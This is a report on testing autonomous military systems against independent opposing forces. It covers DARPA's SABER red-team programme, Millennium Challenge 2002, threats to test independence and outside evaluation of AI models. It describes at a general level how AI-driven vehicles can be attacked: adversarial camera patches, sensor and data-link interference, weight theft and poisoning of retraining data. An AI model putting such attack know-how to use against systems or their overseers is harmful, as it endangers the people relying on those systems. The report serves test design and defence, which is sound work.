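# Testing Autonomous Systems Against Independent Opposing Forces Whose Plans Are Withheld From Developers

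## What an opposing-force trial is and how it differs from a benchmark

An opposing-force trial tests an autonomous system, such as a driverless vehicle, a drone or a software agent, by having other people or machines try to make it fail. The system's developers do not know beforehand how it will be attacked. Armed forces and research agencies run these trials because they expect enemies to study their systems and interfere with them, and a system that works on a quiet test range may fail under that interference.

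An autonomous ground vehicle might have to cross rough country to a given point, using software that maps the ground and picks a route from camera and laser range-finder data. A team of attackers tries to delay or stop it. They may alter what the vehicle sees, disturb its signals or break into the computers that support it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from the US military's advanced research agency, sets out an exercise of this kind, in which attackers try to slow an autonomous vehicle on its way to a goal.

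An opposing-force trial has four parties. The developer is the contractor, laboratory or research team that built the vehicle. The opposing force plays the enemy. The control cell is a neutral group that enforces the rules, keeps the trial safe and decides what information each side receives. The test authority commissions the trial, owns its design and reports the result. One organisation can fill more than one role, as in SABER, where a single government team designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effect.

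A run is one complete attempt by the vehicle at its mission under stated conditions. The attack plan is the opposing force's choice of attacks, including their timing, place and order. The developer must not see the plan, because a developer who knew it could prepare the vehicle for only those attacks.

### Fixed cases and a searching opponent

A benchmark tests every system on the same fixed set of tasks with the same scoring rule. For the vehicle, it might be 500 simulated routes, scored by the share completed. The software inside such systems is scored the same way. The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications over a specific dataset.

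Suppose the tester draws n routes at random from the conditions the vehicle will meet in use, and sets s(x) = 1 if the vehicle completes route x and 0 if it fails. The benchmark score is the mean, (1/n) Σ s(xᵢ). It is a good estimate of E[s(x)], which is how often the vehicle will complete a route when nobody is working against it, and the estimate improves as n grows.

An opponent looks through the set A of attacks within its means for the attack a that makes the vehicle's expected score lowest, rather than drawing one at random. The relevant score is therefore the minimum of E[s(x, a)] over all a in A, which can be very far below the average.

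A hypothetical case illustrates how far benchmark and trial results can differ. Suppose a vehicle misreads the ground in one unusual combination of light and surface, which occurs on one route in a thousand. A benchmark of 500 random routes has a 61 per cent chance of missing the combination. If it occurs once, the vehicle fails one route and still scores 99.8 per cent. The benchmark is right about the vehicle's average performance in either case, but an opponent who discovers the weakness and can reproduce the effect on the course may stop the vehicle on most runs.

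The opponent may not find the worst case. If the vehicle fails, the trial has exposed a real weakness, but a success shows only that this opposing force found no way to stop the vehicle with the means and time it had. A better one might, so the strength of a good result as evidence depends on how well the opponent searched.

Keeping a benchmark's cases secret helps, but an opposing force also adapts to the system it faces. Under the manual, US testers keep an independent dataset that they do not share with developers. None of its items appear in the training data, and it includes both familiar and new kinds of examples. This stops a developer from tuning the system to the test. But the cases stay the same whether the vehicle handles them easily or barely, whereas an attacker who sees it hesitate at a shadow will use more shadows.

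Researchers have also measured how models stand up to deliberate attacks in the laboratory, but these tests may make a vehicle look more vulnerable than it is, whereas ordinary benchmarks make it look less vulnerable than it will be against an enemy. In most laboratory demonstrations, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the researchers had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. A real attacker seldom has either. The SABER call gives the example of a printed pattern designed to fool a camera, which in the field has to work at the wrong angle, in changing light, and through weather and glare. DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can do and considers it an open question whether attackers can reach that bound in practice. A field trial limits the opponent to what it can do on the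 day, which is probably the trial's main advantage over both laboratory attacks and benchmarks.

Benchmarks are still cheaper to repeat than opposing-force trials, and few test authorities can afford 500 runs against a live opponent. Benchmarks also put every vehicle through the same test, which makes scores easier to compare.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing serves the people still building a system, who test it, repair what broke and test again. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) prescribes this "test-fix-test" approach for cyber testing across the US military. Contractors and the government both run such tests, using teams independent of the designers.

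Operational testing serves the buyer or user and takes place under conditions close to real use. The Department of Defense's standing instruction on the subject, *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), calls for a system representative of the one troops will receive, trained operators, and the threats the system is likely to face in its lifetime. The contractor's employees may take part only to the extent that they would in real missions. Soldiers therefore send the vehicle off and recover it when it gets stuck, and the contractor's engineers are present at the start line only if the army plans to deploy them with the vehicle.

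Attackers can appear in both developmental and operational tests, but the results are used differently. The Department of Defense (2025), in its guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, lists adversarial testing among the methods for preparing a system for its operational test. When attackers find a weakness during development, the developer should hear about it quickly and in enough detail to fix it. In an operational test, the same weakness is a finding about the product and can affect whether the buyer goes ahead with production. A system that withstands attackers during development still has to go through the operational test, because under the 2026 manual, cyber developmental testing does not replace operational testing.

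The 2024 manual's operational rules for AI concentrate on supervised learning, the training of models on labelled examples. They leave out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for those methods mature, so they do not yet cover software agents built on language models.

### Cooperative and adversarial assessment

US cyber testers also distinguish tests by how openly the attackers work. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, the testers examine the system with the people who run it and give them a list of weak points. In an adversarial assessment, a team acts as a real attacker would while the system's operators defend it, and the testers record the effect on the mission.

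A cooperative assessment might show that somebody could feed the vehicle false position data. Only an adversarial one can show whether attackers manage it during the vehicle's twenty minutes on the course, whether the crew notices, and whether the vehicle arrives anyway. The cooperative assessment will usually find more weaknesses per day of work, because the testers don't have to break in first, but many of those weaknesses may never matter in a mission. It makes sense to do the cooperative assessment first and fix the weaknesses that are easy to find, so that the opposing force doesn't use its few runs on them.

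The vocabulary is changing. Before the new developmental manual came out, DAU, the university that trains the US military's acquisition staff, announced that the manual would drop an older six-phase scheme and terms such as "cooperative vulnerability identification". Under the manual published in 2026, developmental testers use cooperative and adversarial tactics as needed, sometimes in one event, which practitioners call purple team testing. Operational testers were still using the older pair of names in October 2025, when OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Handbook* (2025), from the US Navy's operational test force, listed both assessments.

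The distinction is also useful outside cyber defence. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. Cyber testers would call that a cooperative assessment. An AI company that reports red-teaming its model may therefore not have tested it against an opponent whose plans the company did not know.

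### Who plays the enemy

The test authority can bring in a dedicated red team, an opposing force whose job is to find and exploit weaknesses as well as to act as a realistic enemy. A red team looks for flaws that a unit imitating a particular army would leave alone because that army would not know about them. Human attackers are inventive and can combine different kinds of attack. They are also expensive and scarce, and their performance varies, so a contractor whose vehicle faced the best attackers on a good day can fairly complain if a competitor's vehicle faced tired ones.

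The evaluator can instead build the opponent, either as software in a simulator or as machines that chase and block the system being tested. A built opponent can run a thousand trials and be the same for every developer. But it can use only the tactics its makers programmed or it learned in training. Developers who face it often enough can also tune their systems to beat it specifically, at which point it is little different from a benchmark.

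A tournament needs no separate enemy because the contractors' systems oppose each other. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, for example, AI pilots from rival teams fought in simulated fighter aircraft. Rivals have a strong incentive to look for weaknesses in each other's systems that will win them matches, but no reason to report other weaknesses. The rankings can also depend on which systems enter, since A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. Even the winner may lose easily to a kind of opponent that wasn't in the tournament.

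### Scripted trials and free play

In a scripted trial, the opposing force follows a fixed sequence of actions, such as placing an obstacle at the second bridge, cutting off satellite navigation eight minutes later, and setting a decoy near the goal. Every contractor faces the same events, and the testers can repeat a run to find out whether a failure was bad luck. Developers cannot prepare for the script as long as it stays secret. However, the opposing force cannot exploit a weakness that appears during the run. If the vehicle is stuck in front of the decoy for four minutes, the opposing force must still follow the script.

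In free play the opposing force chooses its actions as events unfold, and would put out more decoys. This is much closer to how an enemy behaves, and it lets the force keep searching for the worst case during the run. But contractors' results are harder to compare, because two contractors may have faced quite different fights, and a gap between their scores may come from the vehicles or from the attackers' choices.

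An adaptive opponent is an opposing force that changes its attacks in response to how the system has behaved. In free play, it can adapt during a run. It can also adapt between runs, by following a script during the day and rewriting it overnight from the records. The testers then know exactly what the vehicle faced in each run, and the attackers still learn. This looks like a sensible compromise for a trial with several days on the range, provided that the attackers rewrite the script the same number of times for each contractor's vehicle.

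### From war games to autonomous systems

The colours come from *Kriegsspiel*, an early nineteenth-century Prussian army tabletop war game in which, as Majumdar and colleagues recount, blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations. In the early 1980s the US Army opened its National Training Center in the California desert, where a resident opposing force fought visiting units using Soviet tactics. The opposing force at Hohenfels in Bavaria now fights with drones. DroneXL, a drone news site, reported that the battalion there was fielding 1,900 autonomous systems against an American airborne brigade in a 2026 exercise. That exercise uses autonomous systems on the enemy's side to train the soldiers facing them.

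The idea entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to act as attackers against classified systems. After the September 2001 attacks, the US military also trained officers in red teaming to question plans and assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues consider this questioning the original purpose of red teaming, and think AI developers have largely lost it by concentrating on flaws in individual models.

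DARPA's best-known early trials of autonomous vehicles, the desert races of 2004 and 2005, had no opposing force. The terrain was hard enough without one, and no vehicle finished the first race. DARPA added opponents as the systems improved, with rival AI pilots in AlphaDogfight and a red team against ground vehicles and drones in SABER. It has since moved on to software, and in *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) it seeks groups of AI agents that can continue a mission in simulation after an adversary has compromised some of them.

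## Keeping the opposing force independent

Passing a trial proves little about a vehicle if the attackers had a reason to hold back, or if someone stopped them once they began to win. The attackers must have nothing to gain from the vehicle's success, and the control cell must not stop them or overturn the result when they are winning. The second condition is probably harder to meet, because the control cell usually works for the organisation that wants the vehicle.

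### Who can supply the attackers

The US armed forces usually choose a government test office, and DARPA's SABER also has a government-led red team. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence buying, each service has its own operational test agency, independent of the agency that develops the system. The testers' pay does not depend on the contractor's sales, and they can see secret intelligence about real enemies. But the test agency and the development agency answer to the same service leaders, who may already have told Congress when the system will be ready.

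Universities and federally funded laboratories employ specialists whom a test office would struggle to hire. Most have no product to sell, but they do need the next contract. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, helps the Pentagon evaluate tests and manages its raw test data. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered an end to contractor support for the Pentagon's testing office within seven days. The stoppage disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. A laboratory may hesitate to embarrass a sponsor that can drop it so quickly. Some laboratories also build autonomous systems, and DARPA, in its published answers to DICE bidders, bars evaluators from also being developers, even behind an internal firewall.

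Companies now rent out opposing forces as well. McNabb (2026), in *Red Force as a Service Brings Realistic Counter-UAS Testing to Pendleton*, describes a venture between a drone range in Oregon and the software company Gambit, in which groups of coordinated drones test a customer's anti-drone defences. The partners offer the service to both makers and users of these defences. A small company can therefore test against a demanding opponent without waiting for a government range. But if the maker quotes the result to a buyer, the buyer has reason to doubt it, because the maker chose and paid the attackers and can hire someone else next time. A buyer who hires the red force directly avoids most of this problem, unless the red force also expects work from the maker.

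A developer's own red team knows the system best. It can start before the vehicle is finished, read the source code and explain a failure to the engineer who can fix it, so it will probably find more faults in a week than an outsider would. This makes its work good preparation for a trial. But the work is a poor substitute for a trial because the team tends to share the engineers' assumptions about what an enemy would try, its managers want the product delivered, and the developer knows the team's plans.

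### Money, careers and shared staff

Funding can create a tie that is hard to see from outside. Under US law, an operational test is paid for from the budget of the system being tested, so each extra day of attacks leaves less money for the system. The programme's managers therefore have a reason to want a short test, even if they are honest about the result.

Career interests can weaken the opposing force's independence even without financial ties. An officer who plays the enemy this year may work next year for the general whose vehicle he stopped. Shared staff can also give away the attack plan without meaning to. If an engineer helps the developer rehearse against jamming in March and joins the opposing force in June, she knows which weaknesses the developer has fixed, and the developer can guess which attacks she will favour.

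The most serious risk is a sponsor who needs the system to pass, since the sponsor often appoints the control cell. The cell can favor the system without being ordered to, by ruling an attack unrealistic or running out of time for it, and each decision may look reasonable when it is made.

### The law on contractor staff

The main legal protection in the United States is section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (section 2399 until 2022). It requires a major weapon programme to complete an operational test before going beyond low-rate production, and simulation alone does not count. The system contractor's employees may not help conduct that test, except by doing work, such as maintenance, that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to do in combat. This exception does not allow them to join the opposing force.

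The section also bars the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees these tests, from buying advice on testing a system from anyone who has worked on its development, production or testing. The Director can waive this ban by certifying in writing that enough has been done to keep the adviser impartial, and the Pentagon's Inspector General reviews every waiver. A contractor with such a history also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless its only involvement was testing for the federal government.

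These rules do not mention opposing forces, and the ban on contractor staff seems to allow a red force from a separate company, even one that rehearsed with the developer the month before. That company probably could not help set the scoring criteria. The ban also applies only to major programmes, so it does not cover research trials such as SABER and DICE, or many systems that the military buys by faster routes.

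### The Pentagon's test director

Congress created the Director's office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The services run the tests, but the Director must first approve the plan and its funding in writing. After the test, the Director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. The Director sends the same report to Congress and the Secretary of Defense, and the department may not make its final decision to expand production until Congress has it. The power to approve the plan is especially important in an opposing-force trial, because the Director can reject a plan in which the enemy is too weak.

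On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He cited redundant work that the law did not require and promised savings of more than $300 million a year in his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

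By January 2026 the number of civilian posts had recovered to 45, but GAO found that the recovery was uneven. The cyber assessment team fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine. The land warfare team, which would most naturally oversee a ground vehicle, fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing or ended. Even so, the office now has nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about two.

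Hegseth's case rests mainly on speed. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him telling an audience in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, a late weapon may endanger troops more than a faulty one. A former senior defence official argued instead, in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), that equipment would probably be no less safe because the services conduct the tests and write the first evaluations. This official would worry more about a change in the testing standards. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office has kept its objectivity and independence, and GAO's audit identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon going undetected.

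The office's own staff, however, told GAO that they had taken on extra programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the cuts had left gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. They also worried that the services would use fast buying routes to avoid operational tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route. It had also lost its senior deputy directors, whose rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's, had helped them in arguments with the services. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who linked the cuts partly to the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project. If they were right, a sponsor removed a critic before the test began, but nobody has publicly offered proof.

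The former official's argument is weakest for trials with an opposing force. A service will notice if a vehicle catches fire, but it takes judgement to decide whether the opposing force was strong enough, and a service that wants the vehicle is badly placed to make that judgement alone.

Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also asked for a report on the effects of the cuts, which had not arrived by May 2026. In August the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter from members of Congress urging Hegseth to reverse the cuts. By then the testing office had taken its annual reports off its public website. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).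 But the reports were unclassified, the law requires an unclassified version, and adversaries have had years to copy the old ones. POGO, a watchdog group, has made the old reports available again.

Other proposals would affect autonomous systems more directly. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *S. 4784*, a Senate defence bill would make the head of a possible new robotics command the main operational test authority for autonomous systems, and would also let that officer buy some test and prototype equipment. The officer would then judge whether robots were ready for service while leading a command that presumably exists to get them into service. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that the bill stalled in July 2026, when a vote to take it up failed. The Director's office wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational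 testing. Sharing data could save much time, but a combined test would still have to keep the attack plan from the contractor.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 tested ideas about warfare rather than autonomous machines, but it is an unusually well-documented case of a control cell taking over an opposing force. US Joint Forces Command spent $250 million on it. *The US military rigged a war game*, from the commentator's newsletter Spoils of War, lists 13,500 participants at nine training sites and 17 simulated locations. In a scenario set in 2007, an American "blue" force was to try out a fast style of attack on a "red" country resembling Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the red force. Before the exercise, General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, promised reporters free play in which the opposing force "has the ability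 to win here", according to *Army Times* coverage quoted in *Recommended reading* (2008) on the blog Fabius Maximus.

Van Riper gave his own account in the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He had no access to blue's information during the game, and software filters kept blue's true positions off his screens. He expected the Americans to intercept his communications, so he sent the most sensitive messages by courier, and his airfields could signal to pilots with lights. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and blue did not react. After a second group of American amphibious ships came through the strait the next morning, he struck first, with a combined attack by sea, air and missile. OODA Loop, relaying a trade newsletter, describes the target as a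 fleet of 16 warships and amphibious vessels.

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the simulated hits. By his count, blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. The control cell ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, the cell had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". A fault in the simulation stopped some of blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles, but when the officer excluded every hit by an air-launched missile, blue's losses fell by only one ship.

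The control cell had limited Van Riper from the start. Red could not begin a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. The cell changed the night rules twice in the first days, and under the final version only blue could start a fight on land. The cell also refused Van Riper's requests to attack blue's forces on their way to the region. Red had to justify its weapons in detail, whereas blue fired 117 missile-defence interceptors, although Van Riper reckoned that at most 50 of those types would have existed.

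On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red units had to switch on their air-defence radars so that blue could destroy them. When blue could not gather enough troops to take four islands, the control cell had red surrender two of them. Blue also failed to find the red commander, so the cell scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. StrategyPage (2002) reported that Van Riper resigned as commander halfway through the game.

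The organisers had practical reasons for many of these decisions. They had too few staff to play through the night, and some of their computers were also handling real operations. Live troops were due to land on fixed dates, and the simulated battle had to match them. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision to refloat the fleet, arguing that a force killed on the first day would learn nothing from the remaining thirteen days.

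Pace's argument justifies starting again, but the first battle should have stood as a separate result. The organisers instead continued the game as though most of the losses had not happened, then steered it towards a blue victory. Van Riper was an angry participant and his report gives only one side, but the command reached the same conclusion on the main point. Its own report found that the organisers had constrained free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting had ensured blue's victory. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* also notes this admission. A game with a scripted ending can still train staff and exercise equipment, but it cannot show that blue's way of fighting would beat an enemy who was free to respond.

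### Outside testing of AI models

AI companies also let outsiders test their models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, and METR is a non-profit evaluator. None of them buys the models for an army, so they don't face the pressure on a military test authority that has promised a weapon by a certain date. But their access depends largely on voluntary agreements, so the companies can influence how long the testers have, which version they see and how much of its inner workings they can examine.

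Government institutes can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers and can more easily keep their methods from the company. But a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome bad news about it. A non-profit faces less of that pressure, though it needs donors, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access to the next model. Specialists also move between companies and evaluators, which brings expertise but creates the same career ties as in the military.

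As of December 2026, US federal law has no equivalent of section 4171 for AI models. A company can release a model without any independent test, and its staff may take part in any tests it arranges. The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, but makes the developer responsible for it. A company may delay a release because of an outside evaluator's findings, but those findings lack the legal force of the Director's report, which the Pentagon must have before it can take a major weapon into full production.

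### Signs that independence has failed

Outsiders can seldom watch a control cell at work, but they can compare what it announced with what it did. Rule changes during a trial are suspicious if they all help the same side. A gap between the losses the instruments recorded and the losses the umpires accepted is also suspicious if the report does not explain it.

It is also worth asking for a list of the attacks the control cell refused, with the reason for each. Some attacks must be refused, such as jamming an airport's navigation to test a drone. But a cell that keeps citing schedule or realism to refuse the attacks most likely to work is protecting the system. Knowing who paid the attackers, and whether the attackers have sold services to the developer, also helps. A pass is weaker evidence than it looks if the buyer announced the production date before the trial.

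The opposing commander should be able to publish a separate account, with only the details that must stay secret removed. It is a strong warning if the commander resigns or the account never appears. The Pentagon released Van Riper's report only in 2024, eleven years after it was requested and after five agencies had reviewed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability* (2024).

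## Planning the attacks

Before anyone picks an attack, the test authority names the enemy the opposing force should imitate and the mission it should try to stop. The authority also sets how much the attackers may know about the system, what they may spend, which parts they may attack and what they must leave alone for safety. These choices can determine the result, because a vehicle that withstands attackers who have a week and no inside knowledge may still fail against attackers who have a year and a copy of its software.

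SABER is a useful example because DARPA published the call for proposals, the slides for bidders and its answers to about a hundred of their questions.

### SABER's teams and timetable

DARPA's *SABER* programme tests attackers as much as vehicles. According to its web page, it aims to build a model red team that can assess military AI in the field, and to try that team on ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

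DARPA divides the work among three technical teams. Team 1 includes the companies and researchers who develop attack techniques, plus one contractor who combines the techniques into a single toolkit. Team 2 is made up of the developers, who lend their existing vehicles and drones and support the experiments. Team 3 is the government team that plans, carries out and measures the attacks, and it may draw on national laboratories and federally funded research centres. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that Teams 1 and 3 together form the red team and share everything they make.

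Team 3 grades its own attacks in SABER. DARPA judges the programme by how effective the attackers become, so the team has a reason to overstate the damage its attacks do. The control cell in Millennium Challenge 2002 had the opposite incentive and protected the side it wanted to win.

The programme lasts 24 months and includes two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it tries to lower the share of missions, such as reconnaissance or strike, that autonomous drones complete. Experiments lasting about a week take place in months 1, 3, 6 and 9 of each exercise. In month 1 the red team uses only existing tools and tactics, to set a baseline. From month 3 it adds what Team 1 has built. DARPA expects the red team's effectiveness, a score that combines damage with time and cost, to exceed the baseline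 by 10 per cent in month 3, 20 in month 6 and 40 in month 9.

One bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA neither confirmed nor denied this in its answer. RACER would be a natural source because DARPA has finished the programme's experiments, the last of them at the Army's National Training Center in California.

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in November 2025, but the first contracts began later. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists one that runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the programme's 24 months match those dates, the ground exercise began in June 2026, and its first three experiments would have fallen in June, August and November. The fourth would be due in February 2027, and the drones would follow from March. DARPA had published no results by early December 2026.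 Full results may never appear, because some of the work is secret and DARPA must approve anything the contractors publish.

### The mission and the enemy

The planner first states what the attackers are trying to prevent, in terms the system's users would recognise. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who runs SABER, mentions resupply and casualty evacuation as jobs for autonomous vehicles. Delay matters differently in each. Suppose a vehicle must carry ammunition ten kilometres to troops who need it within 45 minutes. At its normal speed of 20 kilometres an hour, the trip takes 30 minutes. If attackers cut the speed by a quarter, it takes 40 minutes and the mission still succeeds. If they halve the speed, it takes an hour and the mission fails. For a badly wounded soldier, even the ten-minute delay could be fatal.

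SABER's main measure for the ground exercise is average speed, which is easy to record and reveals small effects that a count of failed missions would miss. But average speed does not directly measure mission success. According to DARPA's slides, the red team's goal is to disable the vehicle's ability to reach its destination, and an attack could send the vehicle to the wrong place without slowing it down. The drone exercise avoids this problem by counting completed missions.

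The next step is threat modelling, which means working out who might attack the system, what they want, what they can do and how they would reach it. In its procedures for adversarial assessments in US cyber testing, DOT&E (2014) required the unit using a system to carry out its missions against "validated and representative cyber threat activity". By this standard, each attack needs some evidence that a real enemy could carry it out, and the attacks as a whole should resemble what that enemy would do.

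SABER starts from the available technology instead. DARPA's call describes the red team as emulating "a potential adversary", without naming one, and asks bidders what they could do using physical, electronic and cyber means and attacks on the AI model. This is a reasonable start when nobody knows which attacks work outside a laboratory. Intelligence about how foreign armies would attack AI is also probably limited, since few have had reason to do it. But the results will show what a capable attacker could do, which may be quite different from what a particular army will do.

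A realistic enemy of this kind needs a mix of skills that few teams have. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for government-led attacks on AI companies' systems, points out that cyber red teams typically lack expertise in attacking machine learning systems, while the specialists who have it may not know how a state's hackers operate. DARPA tries to solve this by hiring narrow specialists and putting them in one team. It told bidders that a group with only cyber skills could compete, because others would supply the rest. A team assembled this way still has to learn to work together, which is another reason to expect its first experiment to understate what it can do.

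### What the attackers know

Researchers usually distinguish four levels of access that attackers can have to a model, and DARPA plans to try all of them. White-box attackers can see everything, including the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Grey-box attackers know some of this, perhaps the type of model and sensors. Black-box attackers can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. Hidden-box attackers cannot do even that, and must work from general knowledge and what they see from outside.

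Under DARPA's call, the red team will start without database passwords, preinstalled backdoors on the sensors or model weights. DARPA told bidders that gaining access is part of the attack. Attackers who need the weights must first steal them, which takes time and may alert the defenders.

This refusal is hard to reconcile with the white-box experiments that DARPA promised bidders less than three weeks after issuing the call. DARPA also said it would provide different amounts of information to see how much access matters. Most likely, the attackers normally have to break in to get what they want, and DARPA gives them more in selected runs. They always get general information about the system. They may also get a substitute system to practise on, although DARPA advised bidders to be ready to use their own.

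Varying how much the attackers know shows how much the system depends on secrecy. Suppose they stop a vehicle on eight runs in ten when they know everything about it (white-box) and on one in ten when they know almost nothing (hidden-box). The lower figure would no longer be a reliable guide if an enemy captured a vehicle and copied its software. An army that expects to lose vehicles in battle should probably give most weight to the white-box result. A buyer whose system never leaves a guarded site has more reason to rely on the hidden-box result.

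### How much effort the attackers may spend

The effort budget covers preparation time, money, staff, computing and time on the range. It is easy to overlook, but a statement that the vehicle withstood attack means little unless the budget is also stated, because almost any system will withstand two people attacking it for an afternoon.

A test authority can cap the attackers' effort, or let them use what they need and record the amount. A cap gives the buyer a clear claim, for example that no attacker with $4 million and nine months to prepare stopped the vehicle. Recording the effort shows how much the attackers needed to succeed, which a cap alone does not show. DARPA limits preparation time through its schedule and money through its contracts, but sets no advance limit on computing. It measures the computing used and counts it in the attackers' score, along with the time and cost of preparing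 and delivering each attack.

The three contracts announced by late 2026 total about $12.6 million, spread over both exercises. That sum excludes the government team and any contracts that DARPA has not announced. Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million and BAE Systems $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), which added that more awards might follow. Kitware (2026), a software research company, then announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as a partner. There were 51 bids in all, according to HigherGov.

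In the award notice for BAE's contract, DARPA said it would reimburse costs rather than pay a fixed price because "limited or no historical data exist" for estimating how much effort the work would take. So there is no established figure yet for what a serious attack on an AI-driven vehicle should cost, and a planner who sets a budget today is mostly guessing.

Planners can also misjudge an attack by considering only what it costs to stop one vehicle. If an attack costs $4 million to develop and works on a thousand trucks that run the same model, development costs the enemy $4,000 a truck. Planners should therefore separate the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each use.

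### What the attackers may touch

Laboratory work tends to focus on the AI model, but an enemy could interfere at many other points. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the systems used to develop the model can be attacked. DARPA's slides mark eight such points on a diagram of a typical system, from the ground in front of the camera to the computers that retrain the model.

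Attack plans should account for people too. For cyber tests, DOT&E (2018) counts operators, maintainers, network administrators and the help desk as part of a realistic environment. Majumdar and colleagues similarly want AI red teams to study how models, users and surroundings affect one another. SABER includes some of this, since attackers get credit for degrading the decisions of the vehicle's human supervisor.

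SABER's scope rule lets attackers use any method to gain access, but the damage must come through the AI. They may break into the vehicle's computers and interfere with the model or its sensor data so that the AI steers badly, but they may not take over the steering directly. The rule also bars cyber attacks on the developers' command systems. It bars conventional cyber and electronic attacks that do not work through the AI, even if the attackers use AI to carry them out.

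Without the rule, attackers would probably take the easiest route, and if that was a conventional cyber attack on the steering, DARPA would learn nothing new about AI. The armed forces already have procedures for testing against such attacks, but DARPA argues that they have no equivalent for AI.

But a test under this rule does not show whether the vehicle will get through. Suppose attacks through the AI would stop it on one run in twenty, and a conventional cyber attack would stop it on ten in twenty. The SABER result would look excellent, but a sensible enemy would use the conventional attack. The rule also keeps the red team from measuring combinations, such as an attack on the AI that keeps the crew busy while somebody cuts the command link. Before drawing conclusions about the mission, a buyer would need a separate trial without the restriction, or at least a conventional cyber and electronic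 test of the same vehicle.

SABER's scope also limits its results. It concentrates on AI that interprets sensor data and excludes generative AI. DARPA told bidders to assume that each vehicle or drone works alone, although DARPA might also try groups. The programme does not include strengthening the developers' systems, but DARPA will share what it learns with the developers.

Attacks on training data are especially hard to plan, because they may happen long before the vehicle reaches the course. SABER's exercises include a working copy of the system that retrains the model, so the red team can try to corrupt the data there. When one bidder asked whether the developers would definitely train on the corrupted data, DARPA gave no guarantee. This is realistic, since an enemy would have no guarantee either, but if the developers never train on the corrupted data, the attack uses time on the range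 and reveals little about the model. The problem is worse for large AI models whose makers gathered the data years earlier. *AI Integrity* acknowledges that it is unclear how a red team could test attacks at that stage at all.

Safety limits apply whatever else the plan allows. On a vehicle trial, the control cell would normally keep people off the course, confine radio interference to the range and isolate the networks under attack from those in real use. The vehicle also needs an emergency stop that the attackers cannot access. Each of these limits rules out something an enemy might do. The test authority should report the attacks it ruled out as untested, so that readers do not assume the vehicle withstood them.

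### Scripted attacks and adaptive opponents

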